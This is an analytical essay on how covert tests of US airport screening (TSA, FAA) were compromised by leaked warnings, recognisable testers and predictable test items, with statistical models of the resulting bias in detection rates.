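TSA also argued that OIG had been testing airports, not TSA. This argument has some merit, because the tests concerned access controls, which OIG itself described as mainly the responsibility of airlines and airport authorities. TSA therefore had less to gain from good results than in an ordinary checkpoint test. But OIG had told TSA beforehand that the tests would also cover TSA screeners, and the email mentioned testers getting through a checkpoint. OIG said TSA should have reported the leak in any case.

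The most contested claim was TSA's statement that the duty officer had a legitimate concern that the people in the alert were only posing as federal employees and might be a threat. The claim had some basis, because the FAA had handed covert testing over to TSA in 2002, so reports of FAA testers in 2006 should have seemed odd. But OIG noted that the email described government testing and went to Federal Security Directors and their staff. Nobody sent it to the FBI, the air marshals or TSA's own intelligence office, the obvious places to report suspected terrorists. "Notice of Possible Security Test" is also a strange subject line for a warning about impostors. OIG concluded that TSA knew the tests were authorised.

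Finally, TSA cited the quick recall and denied any intention to tip anyone off. OIG confirmed the recall but took it as a sign that Restovich knew the email was improper, and criticised him for giving recipients no explanation. It rejected the denial of intent partly because NetHub had reworked the alert rather than just forwarding it. The reworking is fairly weak evidence of intent, because a careless employee could also have added an introduction and a new subject line. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for the failure to inform OIG, because several senior officials had weeks to do it.

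TSA added that OIG and GAO had tested its operations for five years without any evidence that its employees had compromised a test. OIG's San Francisco report had already contradicted this in October 2006.

### How common were the warnings?

OIG widened its inquiry beyond Jackson because of what it found there, according to the Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections*. In October 2007, AviationPros reported that the inquiry covered six airports, which OIG would not name. They were probably Jackson and the five airports in OIG's final report: Baltimore/Washington, Charlotte, Dulles, Lubbock and Reagan National.

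At those five airports, the vast majority of employees who had been through covert tests said they had not known about them beforehand. Two employees, at different airports, remembered hearing that the testers were in the region or would soon be "coming through", but none of their colleagues confirmed it. Managers said they wanted honest results. When one Federal Security Director was told that testers were about to visit a smaller airport under his control, he asked them to test his main airport and another small one as well.

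TSA headquarters told OIG about only two other improper disclosures of TSA's own tests since 2002, and OIG concluded that the problem was neither systematic nor pervasive. Its evidence supports the weaker conclusion that most screeners at these airports received no warning. The five airports weren't a random sample, since OIG chose three because many armed officers flew through them and one because it resembled Jackson. TSA could count only the leaks it knew about, and the one at Jackson took more than two years to reach a newspaper. Some screeners also told OIG that they kept quiet about other security incidents because they feared retaliation, so they might not have been open about tip-offs either.

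The public could not judge any of this at first. SecurityInfoWatch's *Lawmaker wants more info on TSA's covert testing* (2008) reported that the department had released a short unclassified document that left out the findings and recommendations. "All the stuff that has meat to it is classified," Thompson complained. A redacted version of the full report is now public.

### What the warnings did to the detection rate

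None of these investigations established how much the warnings changed any detection rate, because none compared results from the same scenario run with and without a warning at similar checkpoints.

The San Francisco records come closest to providing such a comparison. TSA's internal affairs office tested the airport in March 2003, before the broadcasts began. OIG and TSA ran three rounds of tests there during the broadcasts in August and September 2003, and TSA tested it twice more in August and September 2004, after the broadcasts had stopped. Anyone with access to the classified results could compare the three periods, but OIG's report doesn't include that comparison.

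Even that comparison would be rough, because TSA started using more advanced mock bombs in 2003 and gradually made its tests harder. A fall in the detection rate after May 2004 might reflect the harder tests as much as the end of the broadcasts.

Passing all five tests at Jackson isn't enough to show that the warning had an effect. The exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 48% to 100%, and screeners who normally catch 75% of items would pass all five tests about 24% of the time without any warning. Jackson's managers said that they had sent screeners from Hattiesburg and Meridian for remedial training straight after the tests there, which suggests that screeners at both airports had failed some of them. This is consistent with the warning having helped at Jackson, but the airports differ and the number of failures is not public.

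The only account of the 2006 test results is hearsay. Ervin, who had left OIG before the tests took place, told the committee that people who had seen the results had described them to him as "dismal", but he gave no figures. If that description is right, the results were poor despite the email, though they might have been worse without it. The auditors had visited three of the 14 airports before TSA sent the email, and nobody knows how many screeners at the others heard about it.

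The effect of a warning probably also depends on its content. If managers tell a whole shift to be alert, the screeners may search everyone more carefully, including any real attacker who comes that day. But a description of the tester helps them catch only the tester. A screener who knows which woman to stop can search her without having noticed anything suspicious, and may pay less attention to other passengers while waiting for her. Passing the test then shows little about how well the screener would do against an attacker nobody had described.

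In the formula for the error, a perfect description makes *r* equal to 1, because screeners recognise every tester, and *f* close to zero, because real attackers don't match the description. The error is then *d*₁ − *d*₀, the full difference between how well screeners search a known tester and how well they search everyone else. The sender's intentions don't affect this error, so a duty officer who honestly fears impostors can distort a test as much as a manager who wants to cheat.

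### Who needs to know

Telling nobody at the airport about a test would be the simplest way to prevent such leaks, but it could be dangerous. A screener who finds a realistic mock bomb may call armed police, who would have no reason to think the person carrying it was harmless. Managers might also evacuate a terminal, which can be expensive, as the 2003 breach at San Francisco showed. TSA guards against both by giving the police and the Federal Security Director short notice. OIG also decided to keep notifying Directors, partly as a courtesy, because it is outside TSA's chain of command and wanted to avoid conflicts with airport operations.

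GAO's investigators worked without such notice. At the 2007 hearing, Kutz (2007) explained in *Investigative Operations* that GAO instead protected them by having a second team of investigators wait around the test site and watch for trouble. If somebody uncovered the operation, the investigators would immediately identify themselves and tell the police that it was a test. Because the investigators did not consult insiders when planning a test, agency officials had no details to leak.

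GAO's method gives testers some protection without warning the agency, but a backup team may not be able to step in before an armed officer reacts. The method also needs extra people for every test, which would burden TSA's large programme much more than GAO's occasional operations.

Each additional person who knows about a test makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each of them independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five people, 39% with 50, and 85% with the 187 who received the 2006 email. In practice, who these people are may matter more than how many there are. At Jackson the warning came from managers who worried about looking bad, and one manager at a morning briefing can reach a whole shift.

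Giving notice can also affect when a test happens. TSA's protocol allowed testers to ask the Federal Security Director about special circumstances at the airport. OIG pointed out that attackers look for times when the system is under stress, such as bad weather or a staff shortage. If testers avoid those days at the Director's request, they will miss some of the times when screening is weakest. OIG also thought that Directors should be tested covertly too, which is difficult if they always know when a test is coming.

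Giving short notice to only a few people would not have prevented the 2006 email. Its description of the testers seems to have come from people who had spotted them during tests in Charleston and Jacksonville, not from an official who had received notice. When the same team tests several airports in turn, staff at one can warn staff at the next, even if nobody knew about the first test in advance. Choosing airports that are far apart, changing the testers between visits and reporting leaks quickly would help more.

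OIG's 2008 report recommended that TSA send its airport security staff a letter every year about the importance of covert tests and the penalties for revealing them. TSA agreed to reinforce the message and planned to do so during its annual awareness week for sensitive information. But the recommendation did not call for staff to be required to report leaks to the testers, although OIG had complained that nobody had reported one in 2006.

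## When screeners work out that a test is under way

Screeners can also recognise a test that nobody has warned them about, for example because they know the tester's face or have searched the same suitcase before. TSA had long suspected this was happening in its local covert tests. In 2015 it paid outsiders to repeat the tests, and the screeners did worse.

### A contractor repeats the local tests

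The tests belonged to the local programme that TSA had redesigned in 2007 to produce a national statistic. Staff at each airport ran them, using role players the screeners were not supposed to know. TSA headquarters already doubted the results because some airports reported higher detection rates than others on the same tests.

The contractor's staff ran the same type of test at 40 airports and finished their initial round in October 2015. TSA compared their results with earlier local results from the same airports. GAO reported in 2016 that the two sets differed at most of the 40 airports, and that screeners did worse when the contractor tested them. TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high, partly because local tests were difficult to keep covert.

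That explanation is believable because local managers had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted described problems getting anonymous role players. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs staff. A smaller one used new hires and borrowed people from the National Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the FBI. In 2008 GAO had already described similar trouble finding enough staff for the local tests that began in 2004.

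Screening could have changed between the contractor's tests and the local staff's, but any change should have favoured the contractor's results. In June 2015, after the Inspector General's tests, the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered more training for every screener, and TSA was delivering it during the contractor's round or shortly afterwards. A more serious alternative explanation is that the contractor's people were better testers than borrowed government employees, which would lower the detection rate even if no screener ever recognised a tester.

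TSA extended the contractor's work by six months, and officials said the differences then shrank. They credited better communication with the Federal Security Directors about what the contractor had found. The differences may have shrunk because local tests became more covert, but they would also have shrunk if screeners had learned to spot the contractor's testers. In that case, the local results would have been no more trustworthy than before.

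### Field teams and headquarters teams

In 2016 TSA replaced the local programme and made this kind of check routine. Local staff still ran most of the tests, now in about 80 Field Evaluation Teams, which worked through a set of scenarios that headquarters changed every six months. Each quarter, headquarters picked three of the current scenarios and sent Headquarters Evaluation Teams to repeat them. The roughly 30 people on the headquarters teams were screeners and supervisors who had applied for the job and received extra training in covert testing.

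This is a *matched comparison*, in which testers run the same scenario in two forms, one easier to recognise than the other, and compare the results. TSA's managers expected the headquarters testers to keep their tests covert more easily because they had no connection with the airports they visited. If the field teams kept their tests equally covert, both groups should have produced similar national detection rates. TSA set a limit, which it has not published, on how many percentage points apart the rates could be before it doubted the local results.

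GAO made the comparison itself, using records of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. The auditors split the records into three six-month periods and kept only scenarios that both kinds of team had tested. They left out tests with enhanced screening, which includes a pat-down and a more thorough bag search, because screeners tend to find more items that way.

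In every period, the headquarters teams found lower detection rates at the checkpoint, both for items on the tester's body and for items in carry-on bags, and the differences exceeded TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the difference between the two groups' results was within the limit.

Chance is a poor explanation for the checkpoint results. There were six comparisons, covering two kinds of test in each of three periods. If neither group had an advantage and the comparisons were independent, the headquarters rate would be lower in all six about once in 64 times. The comparisons weren't fully independent, since several involved the same teams and airports, but the differences also had to exceed the limit.

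The mix of airports might explain part of the gap. GAO counted field tests from all airports, including small ones that the headquarters teams generally didn't visit, and screeners at smaller airports may be better. GAO had found in its earlier audit that they scored higher in a separate TSA programme that checked how well screeners followed procedures and dealt with passengers. But the contractor's results had differed from the local ones in the same direction, even though both sets came from the same 40 airports.

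The agreement on checked baggage fits the idea that screeners at the checkpoint recognized the testers, because screeners often handle checked bags out of sight of their owners. It also counts against the idea that field teams simply made easier test bags, since easier bags should have raised their detection rate for checked baggage too. This second argument isn't conclusive, because checked baggage screening relies heavily on machines that alarm automatically, and these may respond to a simulated explosive in much the same way however the team packed the rest of the bag. Checkpoint screening depends more on a person interpreting an X-ray image.

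TSA officials said the gap had generally narrowed by early 2018, although it was still above the limit for checkpoint tests. From fiscal year 2018, staying within the limit counted in the annual evaluations of Federal Security Directors. A Director could do this by making local tests more covert, or by making sure screeners did well when the headquarters team arrived, through better training or a tip-off.

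### What gave the tests away

GAO's auditors watched 19 headquarters tests at three airports and three field tests at another. Screeners passed all three field tests, while the auditors saw "numerous failures" in the headquarters tests. Three passes are very little evidence, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%. The cues that the auditors came across are more informative:

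- **The coordinator.** During field tests that screeners passed, the TSA official in charge of the tests was standing at the checkpoint. Local testing officials said that this was routine.
- **The bag.** At another airport, a screener said that he and his colleagues often knew about a field test because officials used the same bag for all of them.
- **The tester.** Before 2016, some testers from Inspection, TSA's own red team, kept going back to the same airports, so screeners were more likely to recognise them.

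A familiar bag or face identifies the test itself, much as a leaked description of the tester would. The coordinator's presence only suggests that a test is happening somewhere at the checkpoint, so it works more like a general warning to be alert.

GAO did not establish how often screeners noticed these cues or acted on them. Experiments suggest, though, that people search differently when they expect to find something. The paper *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* summarises earlier work in which people doing an artificial baggage task missed four times as many targets when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Transportation security officers show the effect as well. This seems to be partly because people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, whereas a screener who suspects a test has a reason to slow down.

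### How much a single cue reveals

Tests are rare, so even a very good cue may leave a screener unsure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one passenger in 10,000 is a tester. A particular cue, such as a familiar suitcase, appears in 80% of tests and with 0.1% of ordinary passengers. Out of a million passengers:

- 100 are testers, and 80 of them have the cue.
- 999,900 are ordinary passengers, and about 1,000 of them have it.

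Of the roughly 1,080 passengers with the cue, 80 are testers, so seeing the cue raises the chance that a passenger is a tester from 0.01% to about 7.4%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds. The cue is 800 times as common in tests as in ordinary cases (80% divided by 0.1%), so seeing it multiplies the odds of a test by 800, from 1/9,999 to about 0.08.

A passenger with the cue has only a 7% chance of being a tester, but a screener doesn't have to be sure that she is being tested before she changes her behaviour. That chance may be enough to make her look again, because a closer look at one bag takes little time, while failing a test means losing a screening function until she has been retrained.

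Cues also add up. If the coordinator is also at the checkpoint, and this cue is independent of the suitcase and equally strong, the chance of a test rises to over 98%. A screener who has heard from colleagues that testers are in the terminal might start from a chance of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the familiar suitcase alone would then raise that chance to 89%.

But a cue loses most of its value if it becomes common when no test is under way. If 1% of ordinary passengers had such a suitcase, seeing one would raise the chance of a test to only 0.8%. Test coordinators could make their presence a weaker cue by regularly standing at checkpoints on days without tests, or they could stay away from checkpoints altogether.

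Researchers have measured how often cues occur in a related kind of test called threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. This gives screeners practice and records how many of the pictures they find. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 24% had visible artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these faults.

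The faults were far more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag or suitcase (8%). An airport that wanted fewer obvious tests could therefore start with the projections onto loose items.

These figures probably overstate what a busy screener would notice. The raters knew that every image contained an artificial threat, and they could have the software mark it with a red frame. When they judged the images as a whole, they thought only 14% looked artificial. They also rated no images of real threats or ordinary bags, so the study measures how common the cues are in test images but not in other images. Bayes' theorem requires both rates to calculate the probability that an image with these cues is a test.

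At a checkpoint, a screener who recognises a tester still has to find the item. With a projected image, noticing the artefact can be enough to find the threat, so a screener could score well by looking for bad image editing instead of weapons. At many airports, a low score sends the screener to remedial training, which gives her a good reason to learn to spot the artefacts.

### How Inspection tried to stay unnoticed

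The suitcase example helps explain several of the rules Inspection adopted when it redesigned its own tests in 2016. Some of these rules keep screeners from suspecting a test in the first place. GAO saw Inspection's team notify the Federal Security Director only immediately before testing began. The team then tested two checkpoints at the same time, ran two scenarios at each, and left the airport after that initial round.

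Inspection's managers explained that once screeners at one checkpoint learn about a test, they can't reliably be kept from telling screeners at the others. Anyone tested in a second round might already think there is a 1 in 100 chance, or much higher, that a given passenger is a tester, and would need only a weak cue to recognise the real one.

Other rules remove cues that could reveal a test. Testers may not return to an airport within a set period, and they use background stories for the same reason. Analysts must also decide before testing begins which kinds of results they will discard, such as those from officers already tested with the same item, so that nobody can later drop an inconvenient result by calling it compromised.

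Leaving after one round is expensive. If every visit produced four tests, as the one the auditors watched did, a programme of 12,000 tests a year would require 3,000 visits. This is one reason TSA could hardly run its whole local programme this way. The extra travel does have a statistical benefit, because the same number of tests is more informative when spread across many airports than when concentrated at a few.

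TSA gave its field teams cheaper rules in guidance from December 2016 and January 2017. Teams were to vary the time of day and the day of the month, and not to recruit testers from the airport they were going to test. They could also use a wider range of testers, including contractors in administrative and maintenance jobs. These were sensible changes, but GAO found the reused bag and the coordinator at the checkpoint after the guidance had come out. The programme's manager agreed that TSA needed to do more to assure the quality of the results, but said a lack of resources had prevented any action. That is a fairly weak excuse in the coordinator's case, since moving him away from the checkpoint would have needed no extra resources.

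### Why the gap does not give the recognition rate

It would be useful to know what share of the field tests screeners recognised. That share is the *r* of the earlier formula for the measured detection rate. With *A* for the detection rate when screeners are aware of the test and *U* for the rate when they are unaware of it (the earlier *d*₁ and *d*₀), the formula becomes:

observed detection = *r*·*A* + (1 − *r*)·*U* = *U* + *r*·(*A* − *U*)

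Suppose screeners detect 90% of items when they recognise a test and 50% when they don't, and the observed detection rate is 70%. If *r* is the share of tests they recognise, then 70 = 50 + *r* × 40, so *r* is one half.

TSA knew the observed rate for its field tests. It could also use the headquarters teams' rate as an estimate of *U*, assuming that screeners never recognised those teams. But it didn't know *A*. The gap between the two rates is *r*·(*A* − *U*), so it gives only the product of how often screeners recognise tests and how much difference recognition makes. With an observed rate of 70% and a *U* of 50%, all of the following fit equally well:

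| Detection when screeners recognise the test (*A*) | Share of tests recognised (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 70% | 100% |

The rates do set a lower limit on *r*, which must be at least 40% in this example because *A* can't be more than 100%. Someone with access to TSA's classified rates could do the same calculation for the real tests, but the public can't.

*U* is enough to judge how well screeners deal with people they don't suspect, and it is 50% in every row. *A* matters more for deciding how to improve that rate. If screeners find every item when they know about the test, they have the necessary skill, and TSA should worry about attention and motivation. If they find only 70% even then, they need better training or equipment.

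All of this assumes that recognition is the only difference between the two kinds of test, but the bags also differed. TSA sent airports standard kits with some of the materials, such as simulated explosives, but each field team had to buy the other items and assemble the bag from written instructions. TSA officials told GAO that differences in how teams built the bags could make items easier or harder to find.

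Random variation among 80 teams would mostly average out in a national detection rate, so differences in bag difficulty would explain the gap only if field teams tended to build easier bags than the headquarters teams did. If easier bags accounted for 8 points of a 20-point gap, recognition would account for the other 12. With *A* and *U* still 40 points apart, *r* would be 30% instead of 50%. The headquarters testers' extra training could have had a similar effect if it made them more convincing as passengers.

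The gap might also understate the problem. Screeners may have recognised some headquarters testers too, since a fairly small group visited airports every quarter. If screeners recognised 50% of field tests and 20% of headquarters tests, the observed rates in the example would be 70% and 58%. The gap would shrink to 12 points, and the headquarters rate would still be 8 points too high. Screeners might also have seen a scenario in a field test before the headquarters team repeated it, which would have made the headquarters test easier to pass.

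TSA could have separated these explanations by having the teams exchange bags. If the gap remained when field testers carried bags that headquarters had built, the bags could not be the cause. If the gap disappeared, it probably didn't matter much whether screeners recognized the testers, although it might still matter whether they recognized a reused bag.

TSA instead stopped using headquarters tests as a check in December 2018, according to GAO's follow-up notes. It had found both groups' results unreliable, so even the headquarters rate was a doubtful estimate of *U*. For the replacement, Index Testing, TSA trained special teams, standardised all the test items and set rules for the day and time of each test. Standard items remove the differences between bags, but they could become a cue themselves if the same screeners see them repeatedly.

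### Asking the people being tested

Medical researchers have a more direct way to find *r*. They sometimes send actors, called simulated or standardised patients, to doctors and pharmacists to learn how they treat real patients. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, the researchers told pharmacists to expect such visits and asked them to telephone whenever they suspected one. The pharmacists had to give the date, the time and the drug dispensed, so that the researchers could check each report and exclude any visit the pharmacists had detected.

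The recognition rate can be very low. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three reports that had measured it, in which clinicians detected about 3% of the standardised patients. If recognition raised performance by 40 percentage points, a 3% rate would inflate the average result by only 1.2 points.

Airports could do something similar by letting screeners record a suspected test before anyone tells them the result. Asking afterwards is less reliable, because a screener who has just failed may not want to admit that she recognised the tester. Reports about ordinary passengers would also show how often screeners suspect a test when there isn't one. But screeners who have to report testers may spend more time looking for them.

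Such reports would also give separate detection rates for recognised and unrecognised tests, but recognition would not necessarily explain the difference. An attentive screener is more likely to notice both the familiar suitcase and the bomb inside it, and might have found the bomb without recognising the suitcase.

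## When the content of tests becomes predictable

A screener may know what testers usually carry even if she can't tell who the testers are. If they have used the same model of gun for ten years, she will become good at spotting that gun, whether or not she suspects a test. Keeping the testers anonymous doesn't prevent this, because she isn't treating them differently from other passengers. Her test results will overstate how well she would detect other items.

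The error from badly chosen items has a simple form. For each type of item *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the detection rate, *w*ᵢ its share of the tests and *a*ᵢ its share of real attacks. Then:

- measured detection rate = Σ *w*ᵢ·*d*ᵢ
- detection rate against real attackers = Σ *a*ᵢ·*d*ᵢ
- error = Σ (*w*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)·*d*ᵢ

An unrepresentative choice of items can bias the measured detection rate in either direction. Predictability biases it upwards, because *d*ᵢ rises for the items that testers use most. Suppose there are two types of item, attackers use them equally often, and testers use the first in 90% of tests. Screeners at first catch 60% of both types, so the measured rate matches the rate against attackers. Practice then raises the detection rate for the first type to 90% and leaves the second at 60%. The measured rate rises from 60% to 87%, while the rate against attackers rises only to 75%. That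 15-point improvement against attackers is real, but it would disappear if they switched to the second type.

### The FAA's standard test objects

Before 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested screeners mostly with a standard set of objects, such as guns, which its agents carried while posing as passengers. GAO reported in June 2000 that the FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when its screeners missed one of these objects. The FAA also used simulated bombs that were harder to detect and more like what terrorists used, but it considered those tests training and did not fine airlines when screeners failed them.

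Some early detection rates are public. Mead (1987) gave Congress the rates from 1978 to 1982 in *FAA's Preboard Passenger Screening Process*, and GAO had published the overall 1986 result two months earlier.

| Period | Tests | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 700 X-ray tests | 87% |
| 1981 | X-ray and metal detector tests | 89% |
| 1982 | X-ray and metal detector tests | 83% |
| September–December 1986 | 2,419 X-ray, metal detector and physical search tests | 80% |

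The 1986 average hides a wide spread. At the 28 major airports whose results GAO analysed, detection rates ran from 34% to 99%.

Mead, then at GAO, gave two reasons why even these rates might be too high. Screeners in some places knew the FAA's inspectors well, which the FAA acknowledged might explain some of the high scores. The test procedures also made detection easier, even when screeners didn't know the inspector. Inspectors could pack only two or three other things with the weapon, such as a sweater, a book and a shirt, and they weren't allowed to hide it among them.

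GAO's staff also watched a test in which nobody seems to have recognised the object. The X-ray operator picked out a bag containing a mock pipe bomb, but the colleague who searched it by hand did not realise that the pipe bomb was a weapon, put the bomb back and let the tester go on to the gate.

The FAA stopped releasing its test results in 1997. Nine days after the September 11 attacks, GAO told a Senate committee that detection rates had continued to decline between 1991 and 1999, and that they fell further when tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might do. GAO could not publish the rates, but it did report a comparison from 1998, when the FAA and an unnamed foreign country tested screeners in both countries with the same objects and procedures. The foreign screeners' detection rate was more than twice the American one, so the American screeners must have found fewer than half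 of the objects.

Realistic tests could have produced lower detection rates because the objects were harder to see, or because screeners had learned to recognize the standard objects and little else. To separate these explanations, the FAA would have needed to test screeners with new objects that were no harder to see than the standard ones, such as an unfamiliar gun of the same size. GAO reported no such comparison.

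Steve Elson, a former member of the FAA's red team, blamed the standard tests. In CBS News' *How Secure Are Our Airports?*, broadcast soon after the attacks, he said screeners learned in training what the approved test objects looked like. One was an old dynamite bomb with a huge clock, usually in an otherwise empty bag. He said screeners succeeded on 90% to 95% of the standard tests but failed many of his team's tests 90% to 95% of the time. When he used a more sophisticated mock bomb, they caught him once in 50 to 60 attempts.

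This is one critic's recollection, and familiarity with the objects can't explain all of the gap he described, because his bomb was much harder to detect and, he said, the FAA often told airports when it would test them. The easy tests may have continued after the FAA's programme ended. After results from TSA's first months leaked in July 2002, a retired FAA agent complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Security Flaws Bring Criticism* that the undercover officers had instructions not to make dummy weapons difficult to find.

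Easy objects also spoiled the FAA's measure of progress. For carry-on bags, the agency combined results for standard objects and simulated bombs into one detection rate. That rate rose in fiscal year 1999, although the rates for standard objects and for bombs had both fallen. The FAA had run proportionally more of the easy tests. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

- **Year 1:** half of the tests use standard objects, and screeners find 80% of those and 40% of the bombs. The combined rate is 60%.
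- **Year 2:** four fifths of the tests use standard objects, and screeners find 75% of those and 35% of the bombs. The combined rate is 67%.

FAA security officials said the agents chose the objects themselves and that nobody had considered the effect of changing the mix of objects. GAO recommended separate goals for the two kinds of test. The FAA declined because the Department of Transportation wanted to limit the number of its goals. That is a poor reason to keep a combined goal, since the results can improve while screening gets worse.

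### Thirty scenarios and one expedited lane

TSA's later tests used a much wider range of scenarios but still left gaps. Its Security Operations office planned 30 scenarios for fiscal year 2017. GAO found that only one went through the expedited lane, where passengers TSA considers low-risk keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. TSA's 2016 risk assessment listed 20 attacks that could come through that lane. GAO also found that the items TSA selected for checkpoint tests did not reflect the threats in the assessment.

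The officials who chose the scenarios did not use TSA's formal risk assessments or consult intelligence agencies. They said they relied mainly on professional judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong, and wanted to cover the full range of those procedures. This is a sensible way to check whether screeners follow the rules, but it is much less suitable for estimating how well screening would stop likely attacks. GAO recommended that TSA also consider risk.

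A single scenario can reveal little about 20 different attacks, and screeners may learn from experience that tests in the expedited lane are rare. However, these counts don't show how often TSA tested each scenario or how likely each attack is.

Because the scenarios changed only every six months, screeners also had time to learn them. If TSA divided the 30 scenarios evenly between the two halves of the year, about 15 were in use at a time, and screeners who had been through a test could describe it to colleagues. The visiting headquarters teams were a poor check on this learning, because if screeners had learned a scenario, both teams' results would be too high and the gap between them might not change.

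### When to announce what will be checked

Predictable tests sometimes make sense. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) used police patrols on a road to model when an examiner should announce what an exam will cover.

Suppose ten police officers patrol 100 miles of road, and each can watch one mile. Speeding along a mile is worth $5 to a driver, and the fine is $20. If the officers' positions are secret, the driver has a one in ten chance of meeting one on each mile, so he speeds everywhere because the expected fine is only $2 a mile. If the police announce their positions, he slows down on the ten watched miles, where speeding would bring a certain $20 fine.

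With a fine of $60, secrecy works better. The expected fine is now $6 a mile, so the driver obeys the limit on all 100 miles. Announcing the positions would still make him obey it on only ten. In general, secrecy works better when the chance of being caught times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. When that product is smaller, announcing the positions at least concentrates the incentive where it can change behaviour.

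In the school version of the analysis, topics replace miles of road, and the effort of studying replaces the gain from speeding. Lazear concluded that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test will cover, because they would study nothing if they could be tested on anything. Students who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know what will be tested.

The same reasoning partly justifies the FAA's standard objects, because screeners had so little training and experience that learning to recognise a gun and a few sticks of dynamite was better than learning nothing. In the year to April 1999, turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126%. The FAA required only 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job, and one study found that about 90% of the screeners at any given checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

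The analogy is weaker for security than for schools. A student who has learned a tenth of the subject has a tenth of the benefit, and nobody is looking for the topics she skipped. An attacker may be looking for items that screeners haven't practised finding. If he knows which items they practise on, he can bring something else. The practice still works against attackers who are careless or poorly informed, and against people who forget they have a gun in their bag. Screeners found nearly 23,000 firearms between 1990 and 1999.

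Testers can also concentrate checks on one type of threat temporarily. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policing strategy, and included screening against terrorism among the possible applications. An airport could announce a month of tests for one type of threat and then choose another at random. Screeners would have a strong reason to learn to detect each type during its month, although some of that skill would probably fade afterwards.

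### A simple rule for effort

Lazear's condition also describes a screener deciding how carefully to look at a bag. Let *q* be the chance that the bag is a test, *L* her loss if she fails and *c* the cost of taking care. If she thinks only about tests, she takes care when

*q* × *L* ≥ *c*

Suppose one bag in 10,000 is a test, care takes the screener an extra half a minute per bag, and failing a test is as bad for her as losing 10,000 minutes, or about 21 eight-hour days. Then her expected loss from not taking care with a bag, *q* × *L*, is one minute. This is more than the half a minute that care takes, so she checks every bag carefully. Even very rare tests can keep her careful all day if she can't tell which bags are tests.

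Now suppose that 80% of tests have a cue, such as the familiar suitcase, that few ordinary bags have. Only a fifth of the tests remain among the unmarked bags, so for those *q* × *L* falls to about 0.2 and she stops taking care. Suppose also that she finds 90% of threat items when she takes care and 50% when she doesn't:

| | Detection in tests | Detection of real attackers without the cue |
|---|---|---|
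| No cue | 90% | 90% |
| Cue on 80% of tests | 82% | 50% |

The measured rate drops by only eight points, while the rate against real attackers drops by 40. In this example the cue makes the tests misleading and also makes the airport less safe, because the screener had been searching the other bags in case one was a test.

The change is also abrupt. A cue on half of the tests would leave *q* × *L* at 0.5 for the unmarked bags, just enough to keep her careful with them. If the cue were slightly more common, she would stop being careful. In a real workforce the decline would be more gradual, since screeners differ in how tiring they find the work and how much they fear failing. With the cue on 80% of tests, TSA could restore her care by running 2.5 times as many tests or making the penalty for failure 2.5 times as large, but it would be cheaper to buy different suitcases.

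The lane can also be a cue. If one test in 30 takes place in the expedited lane and a third of all passengers use it, a bag there is a tenth as likely as the average bag to be a test. With the other values unchanged, *q* × *L* is 0.1, and a screener in that lane has little reason to fear being tested. The type of item matters in the same way, because looking for an unfamiliar bomb takes extra effort that improves test results only if testers sometimes carry one. Under its rules, the FAA did not fine airlines for missing a simulated bomb, so *L* was close to zero for an airline deciding whether to pay for better training in detecting bombs.

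The rule leaves out the most obvious reason to search a bag, which is that it might contain a real bomb. Most screeners presumably care about that a great deal, so few would stop searching altogether if a test became less likely. Screeners also form an impression of how often anything turns up rather than calculating *q*, and experiments suggest that this impression affects their search even when they are trying to do well.

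### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In visual search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions, road hazards and X-ray images of baggage.

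A screener's X-ray image can stay on the display until she decides to move on, so much depends on when she decides. In contrast, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance mostly used brief signals, which a tired observer could miss by looking away. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and conclude sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the effect of rarity is a greater reluctance to say "yes" rather than a loss of skill.

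Trying to persuade people to be more careful has limited success. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was showing people bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer. Those bursts also produced more false alarms. US checkpoints handled two million bags a day around the year 2000, and at that volume each extra percentage point of false alarms would mean 20,000 more searches a day.

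Rewards can also improve detection. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward. Under the effort rule, frequency and reward are interchangeable, because doubling *q* or doubling *L* gives the same product. If the experiment is a fair guide, more frequent tests would improve detection more than harsher penalties would.

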